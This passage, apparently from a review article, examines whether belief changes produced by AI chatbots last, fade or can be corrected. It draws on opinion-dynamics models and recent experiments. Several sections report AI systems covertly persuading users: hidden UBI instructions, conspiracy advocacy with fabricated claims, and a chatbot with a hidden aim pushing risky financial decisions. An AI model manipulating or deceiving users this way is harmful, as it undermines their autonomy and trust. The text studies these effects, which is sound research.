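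If the push comes from an AI, removing the AI brings the push down to zero, but the threshold for return is below zero. Removal therefore can't restore this group, however long everybody waits, unless enough people happen to change their minds by chance, which becomes extremely unlikely as the group gets bigger. A correction pushes in the other direction, and its strength matters. While in force, a correction of −0.2 has a reversal fraction of about 0.04, which looks like failure, but a correction of −0.3 has a reversal fraction of just over 1.

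People usually have their own leanings, which also count towards h. If the members lean towards the second option by −0.1, the AI needs a push of about 0.37 to tip the group. After the AI is removed, h returns to −0.1, but the group stays at +0.93, against its own members' leanings. If they lean by −0.3, the AI needs a push of about 0.57, and the group goes back once the AI is removed. Removing the AI can therefore undo its effect if people lean strongly enough the other way.

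How long the AI influences the group also matters. In the group that leans by −0.1, the unstable crossing is at about +0.20. If the AI is removed when the average opinion has reached only +0.1, the whole change disappears, but if it is removed at +0.3, opinion keeps moving in the AI's direction, up to +0.93.

Lowering β for a while is equivalent to heating the magnet. If β falls to 0.5, perhaps because people stop seeing or caring what the others think, the group's average drops to about −0.1. When β returns to 2, the group settles at −0.97, where its members' own leanings would have put it, without anyone having to argue with them.

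The model is crude because everybody sees everybody else and there are only two positions. Adding a neutral option doesn't remove the effect, though. Waldorp, Pham and van der Maas (2025), in *Mean-field theory of the general-spin Ising model*, find that a version with intermediate positions can also settle on one side without an outside push, but at a different threshold. Conformity can also produce hysteresis in more than one way. Kamińska and Sznajd-Weron (2024), in *Impact of Cognitive Dissonance on Social Hysteresis*, separate what people say from what they privately think. In their model, hysteresis can arise when people persuade themselves of opinions they have already expressed in public.

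### Can one person's attitude behave like this?

Psychologists have long applied similar mathematics to individuals, borrowing from catastrophe theory, which studies how smooth changes in causes can produce sudden jumps in outcomes. In its most popular model, the cusp, one variable tilts the outcome towards one side or the other, as h does above. A second variable, the splitting factor, acts like β and determines whether the outcome changes smoothly or jumps.

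Flay (1978), in *A Catastrophe Theory Model of Attitude Change*, proposed message strength as the first variable and a person's commitment to their existing position as the second. In 1994, the psychologists Bibb Latané and Andrzej Nowak instead used the attitude's importance as the second variable. In their theory, people hold unimportant attitudes by degrees and change them gradually, but treat important ones as categories, either for or against, and switch abruptly if at all.

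Han van der Maas and colleagues linked the individual to the group in *The polarization within and across individuals* (2020). They treat an attitude as a network of elements that tend to align, as the people do in the model above. For instance, someone who thinks a vaccine is safe will tend to feel comfortable about it and to book an appointment. The more attention a person pays to the issue, the more strongly the elements align. This reproduces both people's resistance to persuasion and the "mere thought effect", in which attitudes become more extreme when people just think about them.

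*Unfreezing attitudes* concludes that the way to change someone's opinion is to give them information without increasing their attention to the issue. A survey question about the issue presumably increases that attention, so a researcher who asks for people's views before an experiment may make those views harder to change.

The human evidence for this is mixed. Across 14 political issues, people held more extreme views on those that mattered more to them, as Latané and Nowak predicted. *Sudden transitions in attitudes* (2003) tested the cusp model more directly by looking for its characteristic signs and fitting it to large datasets on political attitudes, with information and involvement as the two variables. The results supported the model, but involvement seemed to be correlated with the attitude itself, which makes it harder to treat as a separate cause.

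The broadest recent test of van der Maas's model is less encouraging. *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?* (Hoffstadt, Smal and colleagues, 2025) used five large representative surveys from 79 countries. More involved people held more extreme attitudes, but the model's specific predictions held only for COVID-19 vaccines. For general political orientation and attitudes to the European Union, involvement either had no effect or produced patterns that contradicted the model. The model may work better for a concrete yes-or-no decision than for a broad outlook, but one success among three topics is weak evidence for that.

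Even the successes fall well short of showing hysteresis. A survey in which people cluster at two extremes is consistent with two stable states, but people may have ended up there for other reasons. To show a hysteresis loop, researchers would have to follow the same people as the influence on them rises and then falls. *The cusp catastrophe model as cross-sectional and longitudinal mixture structural equation models* (2015) attributes the limited use of catastrophe models partly to the difficulty of fitting them and comparing them with rival models.

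### Polarization that outlives its causes

Influence can also persist after its cause is removed because people push one another apart. In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) simulated a legislature of 100 members, divided equally between two parties, who start with random views on ten issues. At each step, one member meets another and moves closer to the other's views if the two are similar enough, or further away if they are not. Similarity depends on both views and party, and the researchers could vary how much party counted and how much disagreement members tolerated.

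When they raised the importance of party, the parties suddenly split into opposing camps. When they lowered it again, the camps stayed together until it had fallen far below the level at which they had formed. With slightly less tolerant members, the camps remained even when party counted for nothing. The camps lasted because the members by then disagreed about the issues, and that was enough to keep them apart.

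Macy and colleagues then gave all the members a new issue on which they agreed, to represent a common threat such as a pandemic. If the issue was important enough, it brought the parties back together, but if its importance was too low, the old divisions spread to it. At intermediate levels of importance, the outcome depended on how polarized the members already were. Near the tipping point, runs with identical settings could end in either recovery or deeper division.

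These results show what simple rules can produce, but they don't show what happens in any real parliament. Nobody has fitted this model to data, although two of the researchers had helped build a related one that predicted voting patterns across 30 US Congresses. Macy and colleagues do not claim that their model makes accurate predictions, and they warn against assuming that ordinary voters, or people's feelings about the other party, have the same tipping points.

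### Four explanations for the same follow-up result

Suppose several weeks with a chatbot raise people's support for a policy by 10 points compared with a control group. The researchers take the chatbot away, and a month later 6 of those points remain. Two stable states could explain this, but so could at least three other things, and the researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a single follow-up.

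**Slow fading.** The change may be on its way out. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, build this into their model of people who use a recommendation system. When users stop clicking, their opinions drift back towards the views they started with, and a user with no social contacts loses at least half of the remaining change at every step. (This is an assumption of the model, not a finding.)

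More follow-ups can help show whether the change is fading, as it would be if 6 points became 3.6 after another month and then 2.2. But a change that looks stable may only be fading slowly. In the group model with β just below 1 and no push, a small change has a half-life of roughly 0.7/(1 − β) rounds, where a round is the time it takes each person to reconsider once on average. The half-life is about 7 rounds at β = 0.9 and 69 at β = 0.99, even though neither group has a second resting state and the change eventually fades in both.

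Varying the size of the initial push is a better test. If the effect simply fades, people who shifted by 5 points and people who shifted by 10 should keep about the same proportion of the change. If there are two stable states, small shifts should disappear and large ones should last. If those states exist in individuals rather than in the group, people should also fall into two clusters, with some keeping nearly all of the change and others hardly any.

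A chatbot's effect may persist after the chatbot is removed because something else in the user's changed environment sustains it. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, a user who stops clicking still hears from friends who haven't stopped, and those friends pass on what the system recommends to them. The accounts that people followed while using X's algorithm could similarly keep influencing them after they stop using it.

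An effect may also persist because a personalised feed has adapted to the user. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a person whose opinion is a weighted mix of their original view, their current view and the latest article they receive. The news service mostly sends articles from whichever side has earned more clicks per article shown. If it sent a fixed mix instead, the person's average opinion would settle at a level set by that mix and their original view, whatever they had come to think in between. In this model, then, the person's psychology alone doesn't make a later change last. But the click counts reflect the person's earlier preferences, and the service keeps using them to choose articles.

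Researchers could test whether a changed environment is sustaining people's opinions by resetting their feeds or returning them to the accounts they used to follow, without presenting any arguments. If the opinions then drift back, the environment was sustaining them. Otherwise, something else explains why they persist.

A belief can persist after someone stops using an AI because they have good reasons to hold it. Someone who learns from a chatbot that the local clinic opens on Saturdays will still know it after deleting the app, and that isn't lock-in. Likewise, a person may support a policy because the chatbot gave them a sound argument for it, and it is reasonable for them to keep supporting it.

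Researchers can test why a chatbot's effect on people's views lasts after they stop using it. They can give another group the same facts in a leaflet. If that group's views change by as much and the change lasts as long, the information explains why the effect persists, and the chatbot itself adds little. Researchers can also show people good evidence that one of the facts was wrong. Someone who held the opinion because of that fact should become less convinced by about as much as the fact had persuaded them, but someone whose opinion has two stable states may barely change their mind until the evidence against their view passes a threshold.

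Changing the order in which people hear arguments can also help test whether their beliefs have two stable states. Someone who weighs evidence consistently should reach the same conclusion from the same arguments in any order. With two stable states, the side that first pushes a belief past the threshold can prevail even after the person hears the other side. An order effect isn't conclusive, though, because people also forget early arguments or pay less attention to later ones.

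To test directly whether opinions have two stable states at the same level of AI influence, researchers would raise the influence in steps, then lower it in steps, waiting at each one for opinions to settle. The evidence would be a loop: opinions jump on the way up, jump back at a lower level of influence on the way down, and the gap between the two jumps remains when the experiment is repeated more slowly. Researchers would also have to hold the person's feed and contacts fixed, because a person and a feed that adapt to each other can produce a loop together even if neither would alone.

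Several of these explanations may be true at once. In a group, some members could have good reasons for the new opinion while others go along with the majority, and removing the good reasons might then leave the majority intact.

### Is hysteresis just another word for persistence?

Calling a lasting change "hysteresis" can sound like an explanation without being one. If opinions stay changed after an algorithm is switched off, saying that the system shows hysteresis only restates the observation. Ewing's use of the word met resistance from the start. In a May 1882 letter to George Gabriel Stokes, William Grylls Adams suggested that Ewing avoid it.

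The objection is fair if the only evidence is that a change lasted. But hysteresis with two stable states implies more than persistence. Influence below a certain level should leave little trace, slightly more should have a large and lasting effect, and undoing the change should take a push past a second threshold some distance from the first. The explanation would be wrong if opinions rose and fell along the same curve, or if the gap between the rising and falling curves closed when the influence changed more slowly, even if the opinions had lasted for months.

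A researcher who chooses β and h after seeing the results can fit the model to almost any pattern of persistence, so the convincing approach is to measure both first and then predict the thresholds. De Marzo and colleagues did this with their language models. For human opinions, neither the surveys of involvement nor the experiment on X comes close to such a test. The surveys don't measure a push that rises and falls. The experiment compared an algorithm that was fully on with one that was fully off, in different people, so it could detect an asymmetry but not locate a threshold.

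## How long do beliefs changed by a chatbot last, and do they build up with use?

No experiment has yet raised and lowered a chatbot's influence in steps to look for a loop, but researchers have gone back to people weeks or months after a persuasive conversation to see how much of the change in their beliefs remained. Hackenburg and colleagues waited the longest. In September 2026, they contacted everyone who had taken part in their experiments on UK policy questions, about ten months after the conversation in most cases and about five in the others. Of the roughly 4,000 participants, 2,782 rated the same policies again.

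The AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 in that time. Other participants had talked to human persuaders, who ranged from ordinary survey-takers to professional canvassers and world-champion debaters. The humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still larger months later, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

This doesn't establish that AI persuasion fades more slowly. The AI's effect was 14% of its original size and the humans' was 5%, but the confidence interval for the humans extends to 26%. The AI's effect also didn't fade faster, which may be more interesting. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect that it would, because people tend to lose opinions they adopted without much thought, and the AI gave them little time to think. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters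 took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The researchers also point out that a difference lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling them what they wanted to hear.

At the follow-up, the AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable, nor was its lead over the professional canvassers, who had also raised money for Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more of a new £1 bonus than those who had talked to a canvasser (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0), down from a difference of 14.7 pence originally.

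The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and nearly a third of the people in the policy experiments didn't return for it. But return rates were similar whether people had talked to an AI or a human, and the AI's lead remained after adjusting for dropouts.

### Follow-ups after one week to two months

The closest comparison is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also dealt with UK policy. After one month, 36% of the change in beliefs remained on a set of ten issues, and 42% remained on a much wider set. Both figures come only from people who answered both surveys.

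The claim that chatbots can durably change minds goes back to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In that study, GPT-4 Turbo argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant already believed, and belief fell by about 20% on average. The researchers said the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months" (quoted by Nieman Lab), and MIT Sloan (2024) also publicised the two-month result.

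*Science*, which published the study, has since attached a warning to it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the screening criteria described in the paper did not match those used in the published analysis. The researchers say that a reanalysis supports their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Their September 2026 correction includes 2,044 people in the main analyses, and in the corrected abstract they write that the effect "remained 2 months later" but no longer call it "undiminished". Only the first of their two experiments included follow-ups, at ten days and two months. It had 748 participants after screening, so the best-known evidence that the effect lasts comes from at most that many people.

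Studies with shorter follow-ups found sharply different results. Changes in feelings towards political opponents faded fastest. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 1,104 Democrats to chat with a bot for five minutes. Some questioned a bot playing a typical Republican about environmental policy, and the others debated whether cats are better than dogs. Talking to the "Republican" raised warmth towards Republicans by 9.75 points out of 100. A week later, among the 924 people who came back, the effect was 1.03 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

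That means 11% of the effect remained. But averages summarize these ratings poorly because many participants had rated Republicans at or near zero, so the researchers also compared people's ranks. By that measure, about 21% of the effect remained. When they added 543 people from an earlier experiment, the effect after a week was small but statistically significant (0.12 SD). Everyone in these follow-ups was a Democrat, and the larger study had screened out those with the mildest views.

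Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, found no fading in a chatbot's effect on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. The chatbot explained the idea to participants, asked them to apply it to various situations and then had them invent their own examples. Their humility rose by 0.187 points more than a control group's on a 7-point scale, and the difference was the same two weeks later, when 346 of the 400 participants answered a follow-up survey.

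The exact match is partly luck, since the confidence interval is wide enough that nearly half of the effect could have disappeared. Participants rated their own humility shortly after a chatbot had taught them what humble people do and why humility is good, so they may have learned which answers look best. Despite the average improvement, only 14.5% of those who had the dialogue improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group.

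Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, reported that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements grew over two weeks. They asked 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient or stricter view of four of the acts, and a neutral chatbot discussed the other four without moralising. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating on a 9-point scale fell from 7.48 to 6.98. Two weeks later, it was 6.81 among the 47 people who returned.

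However, ratings of the neutral acts had also drifted down by then, from 5.58 to 5.38. Once this drift is subtracted, the chatbot's effect is 0.47 points on both occasions, so it lasted but didn't grow. This estimate comes from only 47 people. The chatbot also argued for leniency only when someone's first rating was high, and very high ratings tend to fall when people repeat them, which could explain the drop. Teng and colleagues say their additional analyses exclude this explanation. An overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts had disappeared after two weeks.

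### Why these numbers don't make a decay curve

In order of delay, the results look like this:

| Delay | What the chatbot changed | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Warmth towards Republicans (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | 11% (21% by rank) |
| 2 weeks | Intellectual humility (Mahjabin and Baten) | About 100% |
| 2 weeks | Moral judgements (Teng and colleagues) | About 100% |
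| 1 month | UK policy attitudes (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | 36–42% |
| 2 months | Conspiracy beliefs (Costello, Pennycook and Rand) | All, as first reported |
| 5–10 months | UK policy attitudes (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 14% |

A single process of fading would not produce this order. One plausible reason for the differences is that people keep hearing about some subjects and not others. A Democrat who warms to Republicans on Monday will probably have read something infuriating about them by Thursday, but few people will hear further arguments about an imaginary manager and his nephew that week.

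Even the two studies of UK policy attitudes don't fit the simplest curve, exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same proportion every month. An effect that decayed this way and had 15% left after ten months would have had about 83% left after the first month (0.827¹⁰ ≈ 0.15), which is about twice what the 2025 study found.

The uncertainty in the later result is too small to explain this gap. At the bottom of its confidence interval, where only 0.4 points are left, steady decay would still leave 71% of the effect after one month. If instead everyone had answered after five months, not ten, it would leave 68%. Both assumptions together would leave 50%. An effect that kept 40% each month would have 0.01% left after ten months, or about 0.001 of the original 12.9 points.

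The studies may have produced different kinds of change, and the changes Hackenburg and colleagues produced might have been more durable from the start. The 2025 figures come from a study in which GPT-4o used one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random, and conversations averaged nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues used several models, most of them newer, and told them all to persuade with information. Their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the debaters chose which policies to argue about.

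The other possibility is that fading starts fast and then slows. These four invented curves show why two measurements can't settle the matter:

| | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 17% every month | 83% | 57% | 15% | 1% |
| Loses 60% every month | 40% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% never fades, the rest fades fast | 40% | 17% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% fades slowly, the rest fades fast | 40% | 25% | 15% | 6% |

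Only the bottom two rows match both studies, and some of the change is permanent in only one of them. Fading that is fast at first and slow later also wouldn't show that anyone's opinion has two stable states. The same pattern would appear whenever the change fades more slowly for some people or issues than for others, because the slower-fading changes would make up a growing share of what is left.

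*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports the closest thing to a measurement of how changed beliefs fade over time. The researchers, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, built a chatbot platform for their trial on universal basic income. In July 2026, before the trial began, they used it for a side experiment with 4,423 people. They paid participants to bring up social media with the chatbot, which argued to some that social media benefits mental health and gave others a balanced account. The researchers then removed the instructions and kept asking participants for their views.

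While the instructions were in force, the one-sided chatbot had moved an index of five questions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD. The table shows the rest of the series, along with the question that changed most persistently:

| Weeks since the first measurement | All five questions (SD) | Less agreement that scientists consider social media harmful (SD) |
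|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

More than 2,300 people answered each survey, but each estimate still has a standard error of about 0.04 SD, which is too large to show how the effect fades over time. Two different curves for the effect on the index pass within one standard error of all six later estimates. In one, the effect halves every four weeks. In the other, it drops to 0.065 SD within three weeks and stays there. After ten months, less than a thousandth of the initial effect would remain on the first curve and more than a third on the second.

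The change in people's beliefs about what scientists think roughly halved in three weeks, then seemed to hold steady for five more. The increase in agreement that social media does more good than harm started at 0.07 SD and had almost disappeared by the fifth week. People may keep believing a supposed fact after losing the opinion it supported, but these differences are small compared with their statistical errors, and the researchers did not preregister the experiment.

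### How repeated conversations could add up

People ordinarily use chatbots repeatedly, which the single-conversation results above don't capture. An effect that mostly fades could still build up if the next conversation happens before the effect of the last one has worn off.

Suppose that each conversation moves someone by e points, and that a share r of whatever change they have built up survives until the next conversation. After one conversation the total is e. After two it is e + re, after three it is e + re + r²e, and after n conversations it is

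total = e(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

Since r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a ceiling of e ÷ (1 − r). With e = 2 and r = 0.4, the ceiling is 3.3 points, and the total reaches 3.1 after three conversations. With e = 2 and r = 0.8, the ceiling is 10 points, but the total is only 4.9 after three conversations and 8.9 after ten. So the effects that build up most also take the most conversations to approach their ceiling, and a short study could miss how large they become.

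These totals apply just after a conversation and fall to 1.3 and 8 points just before the next one. A survey that always follows a chat will therefore overstate how much of the change lasts until the next chat, especially when r is low.

The share of a change that survives until the next conversation, r, depends on how often people talk to the chatbot. If a change fades steadily to 40% in a month, r is 0.4 for monthly conversations and about 0.8 for weekly ones. Only 11% of the gain in warmth towards Republicans remained after one week, so it would barely build up with weekly conversations. Warmth would reach about 11 points above the control group's after each conversation, compared with 9.75 after a single one, and would fall back to about 1 point above before the next.

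For daily conversations, the same steady fading makes r about 0.97 and the ceiling 67 points, even though each conversation moves people by only 2 points. That ceiling is hard to believe, because the formula assumes that every conversation has the same effect. A chatbot runs out of new arguments, people who have already moved toward its view have less room to move further, and some may get annoyed. However, if part of each change never fades, the formula has no ceiling. With e = 2 and 15% of each change permanent, each conversation would add 0.3 points permanently. The formula also leaves out tipping points, beyond which a change might sustain itself.

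Few studies have followed people through repeated conversations, and most of those can't be used to test the formula. Carrillo and colleagues kept each person on the same topic and the same model through all four weekly conversations. But they measured change by asking participants how far each conversation had altered their views, and they had no control group without chats. They told the models only to point out fallacies and stay on the subject, not to persuade anyone. More than 2,600 people registered, but the dataset includes only those who finished everything, and they may have been unusually keen on talking to an AI.

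In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to have no conversation or to talk to a text chatbot or one of four avatars, including a beluga whale that described how the Arctic was changing. About two months later, people who had talked to the whale still chose more sustainable products in an on-screen shopping task than people who had no conversation. However, they had been offered another session with the whale in between, so the result doesn't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts. It also doesn't show that two conversations have more effect than one, because no group received just one. Only 287 people returned, and none of the other avatars showed a clear difference by then.

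### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The main trial by Velez and colleagues (November 2026) is the largest test of what persuasion does in something like everyday use. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota first spent four weeks getting used to the new chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks and paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.

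In one group of 1,422 people, the chatbot was confidentially instructed to argue against each person's position on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everybody. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. The 632 people in one of these groups also each had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

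Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single overt conversation. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069). The researchers estimate that in a ballot on UBI, the covert campaign would have shifted 1% of votes and the conversation 21%.

The covert effect also did not grow. In seven weekly surveys during the trial, estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD with no upward trend, and none differed significantly from zero. If each week had added a lasting effect, later surveys should have shown larger effects than earlier ones.

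This is weaker evidence against accumulation than it looks, because people had so little exposure to the chatbot's arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen the chatbot mention UBI. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which nearly doubled that share, but 40% still never saw a mention. Over eight weeks, people had an average of 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. Most people never had a second such conversation, which the formula requires.

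Velez and colleagues also tested whether the effect was larger in people who were likely to have more persuasive conversations. They replayed everyone's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The top third went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect did not vary with predicted openings. However, if 1.2 conversations produced an effect of 0.034 SD, one more would add only about 0.03 SD, too little for this comparison to detect reliably.

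Fading may account for part of the tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while a covert mention of UBI could have been weeks old by the final survey. Their own estimates allow a rough breakdown:

- Dividing the covert effect by the share of people who received any covert argument because of the instruction, about half, raises it from 0.034 to 0.068 SD.
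- Among people who gave the chatbot an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the corresponding estimate is 0.14 SD.
- The overt conversation's 0.36 SD is about 2.6 times that.

So missing the message, forgetting it and hearing a weaker version of it may each explain a factor of two or somewhat more. The transcripts show that the covert message was weaker. Sentences naming UBI typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. This breakdown is only suggestive, because people who discuss money the day before a survey differ from those who don't, and the 0.14 estimate has a standard error of 0.05.

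The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the trial ended to measure how long the effects of covert and overt persuasion lasted. They cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, they also didn't measure how long the large overt effect lasted in people who had used the same chatbot for three months.

### Two readings of the gap

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of chatbot persuasion. Chatbots persuade well once a persuasive conversation has started, but users choose the topic and seldom choose politics. On their platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections. They also cite Anthropic's figure that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

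A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and people would notice. Users noticed in May 2025 when Grok, xAI's chatbot, brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. Even the restrained instruction in the trial made users somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the eight weeks, but they were being paid to use it. If users of an ordinary chatbot left, the persuasion would end before it had time to build up.

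The same results can also be read as showing how rarely UBI comes up, in which case they are little guide to subjects that people raise every day. In the side experiment, the chatbot's instructions were just as hidden, but its effect was about five times as large, so hiding the persuasion evidently didn't prevent it from working. The main difference was that the researchers had paid people to discuss social media. People ask chatbots about their health, money or marriage without being paid, and someone who asks about the same worry every evening gives the chatbot far more chances to persuade them than the voters in this trial did.

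The trial also didn't test the strongest version of covert influence. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. A company could also tilt answers on many subjects in the same political direction, although Velez and colleagues note that this would give outside auditors more chances to catch it.

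Which reading is right depends largely on how often people return to a subject and what share of the last conversation's effect remains when they do (r). The trial measured how often UBI came up, but r will remain a guess until someone has a chatbot argue the same point to the same people week after week, with a control group and a survey before each new conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues and Lira Luttges and colleagues both name repeated conversations as a question for future research.

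## Can a later correction undo what a chatbot made someone believe?

A false belief fades slowly and may not fade at all, so it matters whether someone can correct it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, who ran the chemtrails conversation, have tested this most directly. In four experiments with 3,996 American adults, they had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories, then corrected the people the chatbots had misled.

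### Persuasion followed by correction

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. Conversations typically lasted five or six minutes in the first three experiments and almost ten in the fourth. Participants then rated the theory again.

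People who had heard the case for the theory then received a two-stage correction. First, they read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. Next, they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript of the first conversation and the persuading model's instructions. Its task was to find and rebut each false claim. They then rated the theory a third time.

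The persuader in the first experiment was a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. In the second it was the standard version.

| Persuading model | Rise after persuasion | Fall after correction | Final belief | Reversal fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.7 points | 17.7 points | 5.8 below the start | 17.7 ÷ 13.7 ≈ 1.3 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 14.6 points | 3.2 below the start | 14.6 ÷ 11.9 ≈ 1.2 |

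The changes don't quite add up, apparently because the researchers adjusted some of them for participants' starting beliefs. Working back from the final belief instead gives fractions of about 1.4 and 1.3. For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected every participant, so the fractions assume that belief would otherwise have stayed the same for the few minutes the correction took.

The fourth experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them despite its instructions. The older GPT-4o still delivered every correction, and the corrections reversed the effect. A corrector apparently doesn't need to be as capable as the persuader, at least when it can read the persuader's instructions.

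This time the researchers also gave the corrective conversation to people whose belief in a theory had fallen in response to a model's arguments, and their belief stayed down. If hearing about an AI's false claims made people reject everything it had told them, their belief should have gone back up.

### Why did people end up below their starting point?

Someone who rates a theory at 50 already has reasons to half-believe it, perhaps from films, relatives or websites. A rebuttal of the chatbot's evidence will often rebut those reasons too. In the first experiment, belief fell by 12.1 points among people who heard only the case against their theory, so counter-arguments also weaken beliefs that no chatbot created.

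That group also allows a stricter test. If the correction had removed all of the persuasion, people who heard both sides should have ended about as low as people who heard only the case against. They ended 5.8 points below their starting point, while people who heard only the case against ended 12.1 points below theirs. In the second experiment the figures were 3.2 and 12.9. About 6 to 10 points of the persuasion may therefore have survived, hidden because the correction also lowered the belief people had started with. The comparison is rough, because the model arguing against the theory could use any argument, while the correcting model had to address claims already made.

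The notice about deception may also have lowered belief, since learning that a chatbot invented documents to support a theory is a reason to doubt the theory. Participants who have just confirmed that they were probably misled may also report less belief to look sensible. Costello and colleagues measured belief only after both stages, so they can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the conversation.

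### What the experiments leave open

Costello and colleagues report no later survey of the people they corrected, so it is unknown whether the correction lasted for weeks. Suppose the effects of the persuasion and the correction are separate and can fade at different rates. If 40% of both effects remains after a month, the average participant in the first experiment ends up 1.6 points below their starting point (0.4 × 13.7 − 0.4 × 17.7). If 40% of the persuasion effect remains but only 20% of the correction effect, they end up 1.9 points above it. Belief ends up above its starting point whenever the share of the correction effect that remains is less than about 77% of the share of the persuasion effect that remains (13.7 ÷ 17.7).

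In the 2024 conspiracy study, debunking still had an effect two months later, although those participants hadn't heard an AI argue the other side immediately beforehand. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) describes an experiment in which simple "accuracy reminders" made corrections last significantly longer, which suggests that corrections fade without reminders.

In ordinary life, nobody tells people afterward that a chatbot has misled them. Allan Brooks had to take his supposed discovery to another chatbot himself, after he had begun to doubt it. Even when people learn of a deception, knowing about it may not undo its effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Among the 250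 who used an ordinary chat window, belief in the idea the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points.

The researchers then revealed the hidden aim without rebutting the advice. These participants' intention to follow at least some of the advice fell only from 4.24 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale. Some of the advice may have been worth following anyway. The researchers also did not ask about the belief again. Still, many people evidently saw some use in advice they now knew came from a manipulative source.

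The other 238 participants saw labels on manipulative replies while they were chatting, and their belief rose by only 3.3 points. Warning people early may prevent much of the change that a correction would have to undo. But the labels relied on the chatbot's own plan for which tactic to use in each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them.

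Factual claims are easier to check than persuasive tactics, but a misleading conversation may contain few false claims. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate still raised belief by 10.7 points. Someone whom a chatbot has misled with true claims needs the context it left out, and rebutting false claims does little to help them.

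The researchers also didn't check whether the correction undid the side effects. In the first experiment, arguing for one theory also raised belief in others that the conversation hadn't mentioned, and trust in generative AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers report both changes only as measured before the correction. A participant could have stopped believing the chemtrails theory but remained slightly more willing to believe other theories or trust a chatbot.

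Smith and colleagues' results suggest that trust, at least, would fall. After they revealed the chatbot's aim, most measures of trust in AI assistants were lower than before the study. Among people who had seen no labels, agreement that assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 to 4.52. So exposing one chatbot may also make people warier of others that have not deceived them.

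### Why older experiments are less encouraging

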